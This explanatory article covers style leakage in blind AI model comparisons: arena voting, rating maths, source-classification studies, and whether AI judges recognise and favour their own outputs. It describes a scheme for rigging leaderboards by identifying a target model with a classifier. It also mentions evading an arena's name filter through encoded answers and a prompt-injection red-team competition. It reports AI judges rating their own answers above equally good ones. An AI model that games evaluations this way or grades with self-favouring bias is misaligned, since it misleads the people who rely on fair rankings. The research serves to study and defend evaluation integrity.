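# Style leakage in blind comparisons of AI models

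## What blind comparisons are for and how they can fail

A blind comparison of AI models is a test in which whoever rates or attacks a model does not know which model it is. These tests usually compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by having a rater choose between two answers to the same question. They matter because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a tactful email, has no answer key that a computer could use for scoring, so somebody has to read the answers and say which is better.

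Hiding a model's name keeps a comparison blind only if judges cannot identify the model from its answer. Models differ in style, meaning the length, layout, wording and tone of their answers. Style leakage occurs when the style of an answer reveals the model's identity even though its name is hidden.

### Why testers hide the names

When people know who made something, their opinion of the maker tends to affect how they rate it. In an experiment described in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters compared human and AI versions of rephrased, summarized and persuasive texts. Without labels, they could not tell which was which, and they slightly preferred the AI versions. Correct labels raised the scores of the human texts by 26% to 35%. When the experimenters swapped the labels, AI texts marked "Human Generated" also scored higher.

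Brand names can similarly sway AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude grade one another's texts with and without names attached. Gemini's preference for text labeled as Claude's rose from 11.32% to 51.35%. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such shifts may reflect the reputations of real names as much as any bias a judge has toward its own model.

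A label does not affect every judgment. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) let people argue with the same model, GPT-4o, under different national labels. The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust before the conversation started, but the model was equally persuasive under each label. Still, a tester cannot know in advance which judgments a name will affect, and removing it takes little effort. Design Arena, a site that ranks models by their design work, hides identities "to prevent brand bias".

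### One battle in an arena

The best-known blind comparison runs on Arena, a public website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A group of university researchers launched it in spring 2023. Such sites are generally called arenas, and a single comparison on one is called a battle. Arena had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

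A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest to a teenager. The site then draws two models. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least one of them to be publicly available and typically gives public models equal chances of selection. The other may be an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a codename. Both models receive the same prompt, and their answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask the same two models follow-up questions.

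The visitor then votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons from the site's earlier years: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site then draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the ranking, and neither do votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the models by name.

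The site then recalculates its ranking from all the votes so far, including the new one. A new model appears on the public list once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

Other organizations have built on the same idea:

- The French government runs an arena called compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) drew 137,293 French-language battles with a clear winner from its public data.
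- Companies pay for preference studies. After users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators judge 850 conversations without knowing which model they were talking to.
- Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) collected 4,311 blind votes from 68 professional designers on work for 33 client briefs. Designs by humans competed as well, and came second.
- AI judges can replace the human voters. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had the same eight rank the unnamed answers.
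- In red-team competitions, participants try to make models misbehave. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one with 13 models and 464 participants, run on a platform that gave the models a different set of false names for each participant. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the series continued through August 2026.

### From votes to ratings

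Counting wins would not produce a fair ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model one strength score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. In the form that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give it, a model A with strength β_A beats a model B with strength β_B with probability

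P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. Arena computes the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, giving extra weight to votes from pairs it drew rarely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game on the assumption that players improve or decline. Most AI models stay fixed once released, so in December 2023 Arena switched to fitting all the votes at once, which gave steadier ratings.

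The published numbers keep the look of chess ratings. The arena's code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), works in powers of 10 with a factor of 400 and a starting value of 1000. For two ratings R_A and R_B this means

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". Only gaps between ratings carry information, and a win rate p converts into a gap as follows:

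R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If a model wins 60% of its battles against another, it rates 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points, higher. A gap of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and 400 points to 91%.

Gaps near the top of a ranking are much smaller than that. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its ranking software, includes a sample top ten computed from votes released in July 2025. First and tenth place are 63 points apart, so the leader would beat the tenth model in only about 59% of battles. The models in fourth through tenth place are within 18 points of each other.

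### Three ways a name can leak

The simplest way for a model to reveal its identity is to state its name. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested several ways of asking for it. When asked "Who are you?", every model in the published results gave the name of its model family or developer more than 90% of the time, though seldom the exact version. Chiang and colleagues describe how arenas defend against this with a keyword filter that removes conversations containing names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". A user might get around the filter by asking for the name in an encoded form.

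Side information can also point to a model. Some models reason before they reply, and an Arena voter can see how long an answer takes to load. A long wait narrows the list of candidates but does not identify the model. Since February 2026 Arena has experimented with a button that swaps in faster models while the voter waits. Technical traces can be far more exact. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) examined a model that a developer had released anonymously and that did not identify itself. On each of four test prompts, its token count (tokens are the word fragments that models process) was exactly 75 higher than that of a public model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same model with a fixed block of extra instructions would produce such a constant difference. Ordinary Arena voters do not see token counts, so this leak is mostly useful to investigators with direct access.

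Style is harder to shut off because it is part of the answer the rater has to read. A keyword filter cannot remove a tendency to use bulleted lists. *InterPol* (2026) notes that anonymity can fail when a reader can infer the source from the responses themselves. To reduce this risk, *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) removes model-specific formatting and stylistic markers before AI judges see the answers, but only "where possible". The design of a test can also make style more revealing. In the blind comparison described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), one of the two answers always comes from the model the user was already chatting with, so a user who has just read several of its replies can compare the new answers with them.

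### Three effects that look the same in the vote count

If a model wins more often than the content of its answers justifies, there are at least three possible explanations, and the record of votes looks the same under each.

The first possibility is that voters prefer a style without recognizing the model. A visitor asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Model A replies in four plain sentences, and Model B gives the same advice in numbered steps under headings. The visitor finds B easier to follow and votes for it without knowing which model it is. Length seems to influence votes in the same way on a large scale. In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, likewise found that length mattered more than any formatting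 feature they measured. They also warned that longer answers may simply be better, which limits how well style and quality can be separated by style control, which adds style measurements to the ranking calculation.

Even the way an answer appears on the screen can affect votes. The French arena sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of displaying the text as the model wrote it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 265 texts that voters had seen both ways. The same texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Between equally strong opponents, that is a swing of roughly 200 rating points, and it can be explained without assuming that any voter guessed which model wrote the answer.

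Recognizing a model can also bias people who are trying to vote honestly. A visitor who uses Claude every day at work might ask an arena for comments on a cover letter and think Model A's phrasing sounds like Claude. Remembering Claude's good advice, the visitor reads A a little more charitably and votes for it, sincerely believing it to be the better answer. Someone who dislikes Claude might mark the same answer down. Even a wrong guess can bias the vote. In the experiments with swapped labels, ratings followed the label, so a visitor who mistakes another model for Claude may judge it by Claude's reputation.

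A person can deliberately manipulate a ranking without judging the answers. To push a particular model up the ranking, they enter a prepared prompt and use a program to compare the two replies with stored samples. If the program identifies one reply as the target model's, the person votes for it without reading either. If neither reply is from the target, they don't vote and try again. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulated this scheme and estimated that roughly a thousand such votes could shift a ranking.

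The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better anonymity would not correct for a preference for long answers, while login requirements and limits on voting can hinder a manipulator but would not stop a sincere fan of Claude from favoring its answers. The causes are also easy to confuse. All eight judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues favored their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Recognition could explain this, but the judges had instructions not to work out who wrote what, and their favoritism weakened slightly when the names were revealed. Judges that simply like prose resembling their own could produce the same numbers.

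### The argument in four premises

The claim that style leakage spoils blind comparisons combines four separate claims:

1. Outputs identify models. Someone who has only the answer can tell which model, model family or company produced it far more often than chance would allow.
2. Raters or attackers actually make the identification during the comparison.
3. The identification changes their votes or, in a red-team competition, their choice of target.
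4. The change is large enough to alter the result, whether that is a ranking or an attack success rate (successful attacks on a model divided by all attempts against it).

People often mistake evidence for one premise for evidence for the next. A program trained on thousands of answers may easily identify which model wrote a new one, but that is weak evidence that a visitor who reads two answers about candle wax could do the same. Manipulators are the exception, since they can use the program when they vote. The step from the third premise to the fourth can also fail. If the voters who recognize a brand include as many detractors as admirers, individual votes change but the total hardly moves.

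A hypothetical example shows what the fourth premise requires. If one voter in ten recognizes a certain model, and recognition raises its chance of winning that voter's vote by 20 percentage points, its win rate against equal opponents rises from 50% to 52%, which is worth 14 rating points. In LMArena's sample from July 2025, 14 points would lift the ninth model to fourth place, although that model's rating had a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If only one voter in a hundred recognizes the model, it gains 1.4 points and stays ninth.

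## What in an output gives the model away

The first of the four premises is the easiest to test. A researcher can send the same questions to several models, record which one wrote each answer, and check whether a program can identify the model from the answer alone. This task is called source classification, and its baseline is random guessing, which is right 20% of the time with five models.

### How source classification works

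Researchers first give every model the same prompts and collect the answers. If only Claude received cooking questions, a program could learn to identify Claude by the word "oven", which reflects the questions rather than Claude's style.

Each answer then becomes a list of numbers. The simplest numbers are word counts, usually weighted so that words found in nearly every answer count for little. A neural network can instead compute an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that is similar for similar texts.

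Next, the program learns from answers whose source it is told. A basic version, logistic regression, keeps one weight per feature for each candidate model. For an answer with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the score of candidate k is

s_k = w_k1 · x₁ + w_k2 · x₂ + …

and the estimated probability that k wrote the answer, out of N candidates, is

P(k | answer) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N))

Training adjusts the weights until the true sources get high probabilities. If ChatGPT uses "certainly" more often than its rivals do, training raises the weight that connects the word to ChatGPT. With two candidates, the formula for these probabilities is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with scores in place of strengths.

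Finally, the program classifies answers that were not in its training material. A careful test also uses different prompts for training and testing. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did this by keeping all answers to a prompt together, in either the training set or the test set.

### Five chatbots, 97% accuracy

The best-known result comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier, a language model adapted to produce embeddings, on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier used only the first 512 tokens of each answer and identified the right model 97.1% of the time. When it had to choose between only two models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o against DeepSeek to 99.9%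 for Gemini against DeepSeek.

Visitors to an arena can ask anything, so a classifier that works only on familiar kinds of prompts would be of little use there. Sun and colleagues tested classification on other kinds of prompts with four smaller open models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A classifier trained on answers to one collection of mostly synthetic dialogues scored 96.3% on that collection, and 89.9% and 92.4% on two collections of real users' conversations. Accuracy also stayed high when the models were told how to write. It was 93.0% when they had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text without lists or bold type.

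All of these models are now old, but the method still works on newer ones. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained the same kind of classifier on texts of 90 to 220 words from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. It picked the right family 99.6% of the time. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested political analyses that models wrote in assigned roles, which restricts how they can express themselves. Gemini was the hardest to identify, yet even there the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.945. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications.)

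Classifiers become less accurate as new model versions are released, though. Ko and colleagues trained theirs on the oldest of four versions from each family. On the three later versions, the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and to 65.3% when the kind of text also changed. Ko and colleagues' own method scored 84.3% and 74.3%. It fits a separate language model to each family's writing and compares how probable a text is under each, limiting the influence of any single token. Chance was 20% throughout, so versions within a family do write alike, but near-perfect identification requires new samples after each release.

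### Words, layout and opening lines

To find out where the signal lies, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on what remained.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on the five chatbots |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with all text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
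| The first token only | about 50% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Nothing (chance) | 20% |

Most of the signal is in the choice of words. Even plain logistic regression on weighted counts of words and two-word phrases scored 85.5%. Its weights link "certainly", "such as" and "overall" to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. Claude also used very common words such as "the" and "and" less than the others did. Layout helped too. ChatGPT often used headings and bolded the key point of each list item, whereas Claude used simple lists, often with no bold type. The first token is so informative because chatbots tend to open with habitual phrases, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly!"

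Newer models show the same pattern. Modarres and colleagues compared eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. Length, layout and punctuation alone gave 52.4% accuracy, and patterns of words and characters gave 80.1%. The researchers then deleted the opening and closing words, all formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy from length, layout and punctuation fell to 25.6%, but accuracy from word and character patterns fell only to 67.8%. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six models on writing reviews in the style of particular people. Even then, word counts separated the six models and the human authors about as well as neural embeddings did.

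Stripping out Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings and bold type, therefore leaves most of the evidence of which model wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues found that much of it survives even a rewrite by another model. But readers comparing two answers don't count how often each uses "the", though they can easily notice bold headings or a cheerful "Certainly!".

### Why models develop different styles

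Different training data is the obvious reason that models write differently, and *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) tests whether it is the only one. The first experiment used six public base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to chat. The models were about the same size but trained on different data. With a million texts from each, a classifier identified the source 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Some clues reflected how the developers had prepared the data. For instance, the Japanese model Sarashina2 often produced "XXXX", a mask for personal details such as telephone numbers.

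Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on identical data, varying one thing at a time. Each comparison involved three models, so chance accuracy was 33.3%.

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) | 49.4% |
| Random seed (starting weights and order of the data) | 46.1% |
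| Weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights toward zero) | 43.0% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% |

Two models trained on the same texts can write differently just because they saw those texts in a different order. When the classifier used only word counts, changing the order alone made the models about as easy to tell apart as changing both the order and the starting weights. The effects are small, however, and they faded when training continued from 100 billion to a trillion tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces preferences set by the random seed throughout training, but its method examines a model's internal representations, which arena voters never see.

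For chatbots, the stage that teaches a base model how to answer, by training it on example answers, seems to matter far more. Sun and colleagues ran two experiments on this stage. In the first, they trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In the second, they trained one copy of the base model Qwen on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's. The classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

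A company's chatbot will tend to have a recognizable style even if nobody wants it to. To make rival chatbots indistinguishable, their developers would have to train them on much the same example answers, which competing companies have little reason to do.

### Images and captions

Arenas also rank image generators, which are just as easy to identify. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 22 generators from eight companies on 280 prompts from a public ranking site, producing more than 150,000 images. The study appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR as *When Anonymity Breaks*.

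Their method requires no training. Suppose an arena shows an image with its prompt, "a busy street in the rain". The investigator sends the same prompt to every candidate generator several times and computes an embedding for each resulting image. Averaging the k embeddings from generator i gives its centroid, the center of its cluster:

c_i = (e_i1 + e_i2 + … + e_ik) / k

The investigator then computes the embedding e* of the arena's image and picks the generator whose centroid c_i is nearest, as measured by ‖e* − c_i‖. This works because a generator tends to make similar pictures from the same prompt, while another generator's pictures will differ in palette, composition or texture.

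With 30 reference images per generator, the nearest centroid belonged to the right generator 91% of the time, against 4.5% by chance, and the right generator was among the nearest three 97.5% of the time. Ten reference images worked almost as well as 30, and one gave about 62% accuracy. An ordinary image classifier, trained in advance on 44,000 images made from other prompts, scored only 55% on the arena's prompts. Comparing pictures of the same scene removes differences due to the subject and leaves those due to the generator. A similar adjustment helps with text. When Modarres and colleagues took each answer's embedding and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%.

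The prompt also affects how easily a model can be identified. Naseh and colleagues found that image generators were easier to tell apart when asked for an oil painting or an anime portrait than for a logo, a landscape or a city street. Identification was perfect on 30 of the most revealing prompts.

An investigator interested in only one generator may not have access to any others. The investigator can still compute the centroid of the target generator's images and accept any image within a set distance of it. At one setting, this rule was correct for 92.6% of images, but rejecting every image would have been correct for 95.5%, because only one image in 22 came from the target. At that setting, it accepted 65% of the target's images and 6% of the others, which out of 2,200 images means 65 correct identifications and 126 false ones. Access to the rival generators raised the share of correct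 yes-or-no decisions to 99.2%.

A model's style can be harder to detect after another model has processed its output. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe 10,000 pictures. Given a caption, a classifier could identify the model that wrote it more than 99% of the time. Claude's captions emphasized lighting, Gemini's camera angle, and GPT-4o's the main objects and their layout. The researchers then fed the captions to an image generator and trained a second classifier to identify the caption's model from the new picture. It was right at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

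The captions' differences in detail, color and arrangement mostly did not appear in the pictures. So voters in an arena for image generators can see traces of the system that drew the picture, but few traces of any language model that wrote the prompt.

### Two versions of one model

Related models are harder to tell apart than models from rival companies. Sun and colleagues distinguished four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% by chance. Modarres and colleagues compared Llama models in pairs, where chance is 50%. They scored 61.4% on two sizes of Llama 3.1, and 72.1% on the larger of those against Llama 4 Maverick. A new generation seems to change a model's style more than a change of size does. Outputs from the same model at different randomness settings are harder still to tell apart. With five settings, Sun and colleagues reached 37.9%, against 20% by chance.

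Long outputs can make similar models easier to tell apart. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 95% accuracy in distinguishing models within the GPT family by the whole programs they wrote.

### A student trained on a teacher's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. This is called distillation. Whether a classifier mistakes the student for the teacher depends on which models it can choose from.

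A student model can resemble its teacher more than it resembles any other model family and still be distinguishable from its teacher. Ko and colleagues tested six students of GPT, Claude and Gemini models with a classifier that could choose only among those three families. It assigned between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the correct teacher's family. Modarres and colleagues instead trained a classifier on texts from both teacher and student. Its accuracy in telling them apart was 74.6% for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, compared with 50% by chance.

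### Very short answers

A short answer contains less evidence of which model wrote it, though often more than one might expect. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the length of the text and began to level off at about 256 tokens. Their 50% accuracy from a single token depended on chatty opening lines, which a bare answer such as "Canberra" lacks.

There is a strict limit here that no classifier can get past. Suppose two models are equally likely to have written an answer, and they give each possible answer y with probabilities P(y) and Q(y). The best achievable accuracy is

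1/2 + 1/4 × (sum over all y of |P(y) − Q(y)|)

Suppose we ask two models for the capital of Australia. One replies "Canberra" 90% of the time and the other 80% of the time, and otherwise both reply "The capital is Canberra." Because these rates differ by only 10 percentage points, even the best possible classifier would identify the model from a single reply only 55% of the time. If both models always gave the same reply, it would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

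Modarres and colleagues measured how accurately 50 words of an answer identify the model that wrote it, after another model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Fifty words from the beginning or middle of an answer gave about 22% accuracy, and fifty from the end gave 27%. Full answers gave about 50%, and chance was 12.5%.

### Answers with one correct form

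A prompt can also leave a model few choices even when the answer is long. Modarres and colleagues' classifier, choosing among eight candidate models, correctly identified the source of 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, 87.8% of creative texts and 84.7% of explanations. It identified only 35.9% when the task was to rewrite a given text and 39.4% when it was to combine given sources. Those two rates are still about three times chance, but the classifier was wrong more often than right on these tasks, so its guess about any single answer is unreliable.

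Code can reveal which model wrote it, because there are many ways to write a working program. Tihanyi and colleagues had 20 models write server programs in JavaScript, and a classifier identified the right model in 88.5% of cases. Automatically renaming the variables did little to reduce its accuracy, because the models differed in how they passed data through a program, which renaming doesn't change.

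Shorter and more standard programming exercises give models less room to differ. For *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 91,804 solutions by four models to job-interview-style programming puzzles. The models often solved a puzzle in similar ways, so the researchers built a classifier that estimates what all solutions to the same puzzle have in common and subtracts it. The classifier could then reliably identify the source model from the remaining features, such as coding conventions and program organization.

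Anonymity in a blind comparison depends partly on the question. A model's stylistic habits have much more room to show in a cover letter or life advice than in a paragraph it was only asked to correct for spelling.

### Choosing from a list and naming without one

In nearly all of these results, the classifier chose from a closed list of models and had seen samples from each. Accuracy falls as the list grows. Tihanyi and colleagues reported 95.8% accuracy with five models, 94.6% with ten and 88.5% with 20. *Beyond Via* (2026), which classified academic text from several GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models, also reports lower accuracy with more categories.

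A closed list causes a worse problem when the true author is missing from it, because the classifier still names a model that is on it. Sun and colleagues left out each model in turn to see which one the classifier would name instead. With Grok left out, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. One remedy is to allow the answer "none of these". Ko and colleagues' program gave that answer when a text was no more probable under any of their family models than under the general model they had started from. It rejected 68% and 75% of the texts from two models with no reported ties to the three families on its list. But it rejected almost none of the texts from seven widely used models by DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies, though these models were also missing from the list.

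In open identification, the detector must name the model that wrote a text without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested leading AI models this way, showing them a single text and no samples for comparison. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The researchers scored each answer on the lab (such as Anthropic), the family (Claude Opus) and the exact version (Claude Opus 5.5). The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, got the lab right for 59.9% of texts, the family for 41.0% and the version for 10.7%. It got the lab right for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for 35.1% of texts from the other eight companies.

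Fable 5.2 had trouble naming exact versions mainly because the newest ones were unfamiliar to it. It named the exact version 64% of the time for three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, usually giving an older model from the same lab instead. These failures do not prove that new versions write just like old ones, because a detector working from memory cannot name a model it has hardly seen, however distinctive the text. A classifier trained on samples from the new versions does not have this problem.

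Detectors can also attribute a text to a familiar model when another model wrote it. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They may have defaulted to a familiar name. However, they also found Claude's dry wit in K3's texts far more often than in those of earlier Kimi models, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. A voter who thinks they recognize Claude in an arena could make the same mistake.

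How well an arena hides a model depends on who is looking and what they need to know. Anyone who can collect samples of a public model's answers can use them to identify it. An unreleased model under a codename is harder for outsiders to identify, because they have no samples to train on and can at best infer its family or lab. Its developer, however, can generate as many training samples as it likes.

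## Whether AI judges recognize models and favor their own

Language models now do much of the rating in blind comparisons because they can read thousands of answers cheaply. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found AI judges increasingly common in medicine, with OpenAI's models the most popular choice. Unlike a trained classifier, an AI judge has no labeled samples to work from, but it learned to write from web text that came partly from other models. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the better-quality web text of August 2026, so a judge may be able to recognize other models' styles from its training alone.

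### Naming the lab from one text

In an open-identification experiment by Desai and colleagues, 34 models each received the same 75 writing assignments. They produced 2,542 texts, with a median length of about 900 words for news and 2,000 for stories. Five leading models then tried to name the source of each text and listed the features that led to their answer.

| Model reading the text | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right exact version, all texts |
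|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three judges almost always named the right lab for texts from the big three labs. Length and language made little difference. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were right about all 29 texts under 500 words, and Opus 5.5 named the right big lab for 98.2% of opinion pieces in seven languages other than English. But Opus 5.5 never named the right version for any of the 24 models released in 2026, and Fable 5.2 did so once.

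High accuracy on a lab's texts can also come from naming that lab too often. GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts and was right 14% of the time. Even Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI", because it credited those two labs with many texts by smaller ones. These figures depend on the mix of models, and only four of the 34 were Claude models. Still, an AI judge that attributes an answer to Claude could easily be wrong in an arena full of models from smaller labs.

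### The habits that give each lab away

The three best detectors listed surprisingly similar features. They described GPT's prose as cautious and said it hedges, relies on aphorisms, and points out gaps in the evidence where other models would invent a detail. They said Claude grants an opposing view before answering it, has a dry wit, and ends its stories quietly, often with a callback to the opening. They said Gemini overuses adjectives, intensifiers, and stock phrases, and invents sources and quotations in its news articles.

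Punctuation also helped judges recognize models. GPT tends to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks in the same text. Fable 5.2 attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash, citing its stacked, aphoristic endings and, as the more specific clue, its mix of curly and straight apostrophes.

A model's account of its reasons need not match what actually produced its answer. Desai and colleagues therefore compared the answers with a measurement that involves no language model at all. It uses the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. After rescaling each feature to a standard score z, the distance between two writers A and B, known as Burrows' Delta, is the average gap over all n features:

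Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

Among models from outside the big three, the detectors more often mistook a model for Claude if this measure placed it closer to Claude than to GPT, with a rank correlation of 0.85. So the detectors' answers track style even when they name the wrong lab.

### Why Claude gets the credit for Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the best detectors nearly always mistake for Claude, shows how such an error can arise. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3, but none of those by K3. Since Fable 5.2 could usually recognize Moonshot's earlier models, the most likely reason is that the style changed with K3.

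Distillation would explain the change. US agencies state in a joint advisory, which Desai and colleagues cite, that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says Moonshot ran a campaign against Claude between May and July 2026, and K3 came out that July.

Distillation has two rival explanations. One is that judges default to a familiar name, which clearly plays a part. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude, despite finding far fewer of Claude's traits in them. The other is that recent models from many labs have drifted toward the same dense prose. Desai and colleagues removed six measures of density from the stylistic features and recomputed the distances. K3 was still closest to a Claude model in stories, news and opinion pieces, but its shift toward Claude shrank by about half. Density therefore accounts for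 some of the resemblance, but much of it remains for distillation to explain.

However, distillation does not always make a model write like the one it copied. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into its Qwen models from version 3.5 to 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 attributed 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts to Alibaba. A model trained to copy a rival's coding skills, for example, may not pick up the rival's way of telling a story.

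### Do models know their own writing?

In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were worse at identifying the developer of their own texts than of texts by other models from the same company. Opus 5.5 attributed 84% of its own texts to Anthropic, against 99% to 100% of those by three older Claude models, and it never named its own version. Gemini 4 Argon attributed 87% of its own texts to Google, against 93% to 100% of those by other Google models. A model's training data contains plenty of text by its predecessors and little or none by itself, so it seems to recognize its own style mainly by its similarity to theirs.

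Earlier tests of self-recognition gave mixed results. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of a news article and asked which one was theirs. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it rarely identified any as its own, including those it had written. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to identify which of ten models had written a text, and all scored close to chance.

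These results conflict less than they seem to. *Know Thyself?* asked for the exact model, which even the best detectors of late 2026 usually get wrong for recent releases. Desai and colleagues also counted answers by lab, which is much easier to identify. An AI judge can more realistically recognize an answer as coming from one of its lab's models than as its own.

All these models also had instructions to identify the author. A judge has instructions to grade, and may never consider who wrote the answer.

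### Better answers or biased judges

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. It is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing whether the outputs are equally good. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over Llama 2's nine times out of ten, it may be biased, or those nine summaries may be better.

Panickssery and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, but they could compare judges. If GPT-4 picked its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, a GPT-3.5 judge that agreed would pick its own 30% of the time, and the two rates would add up to 100%. For each pair of models, the rates added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair was biased toward its own summaries. The method cannot show which one, or whether either judge was right about quality.

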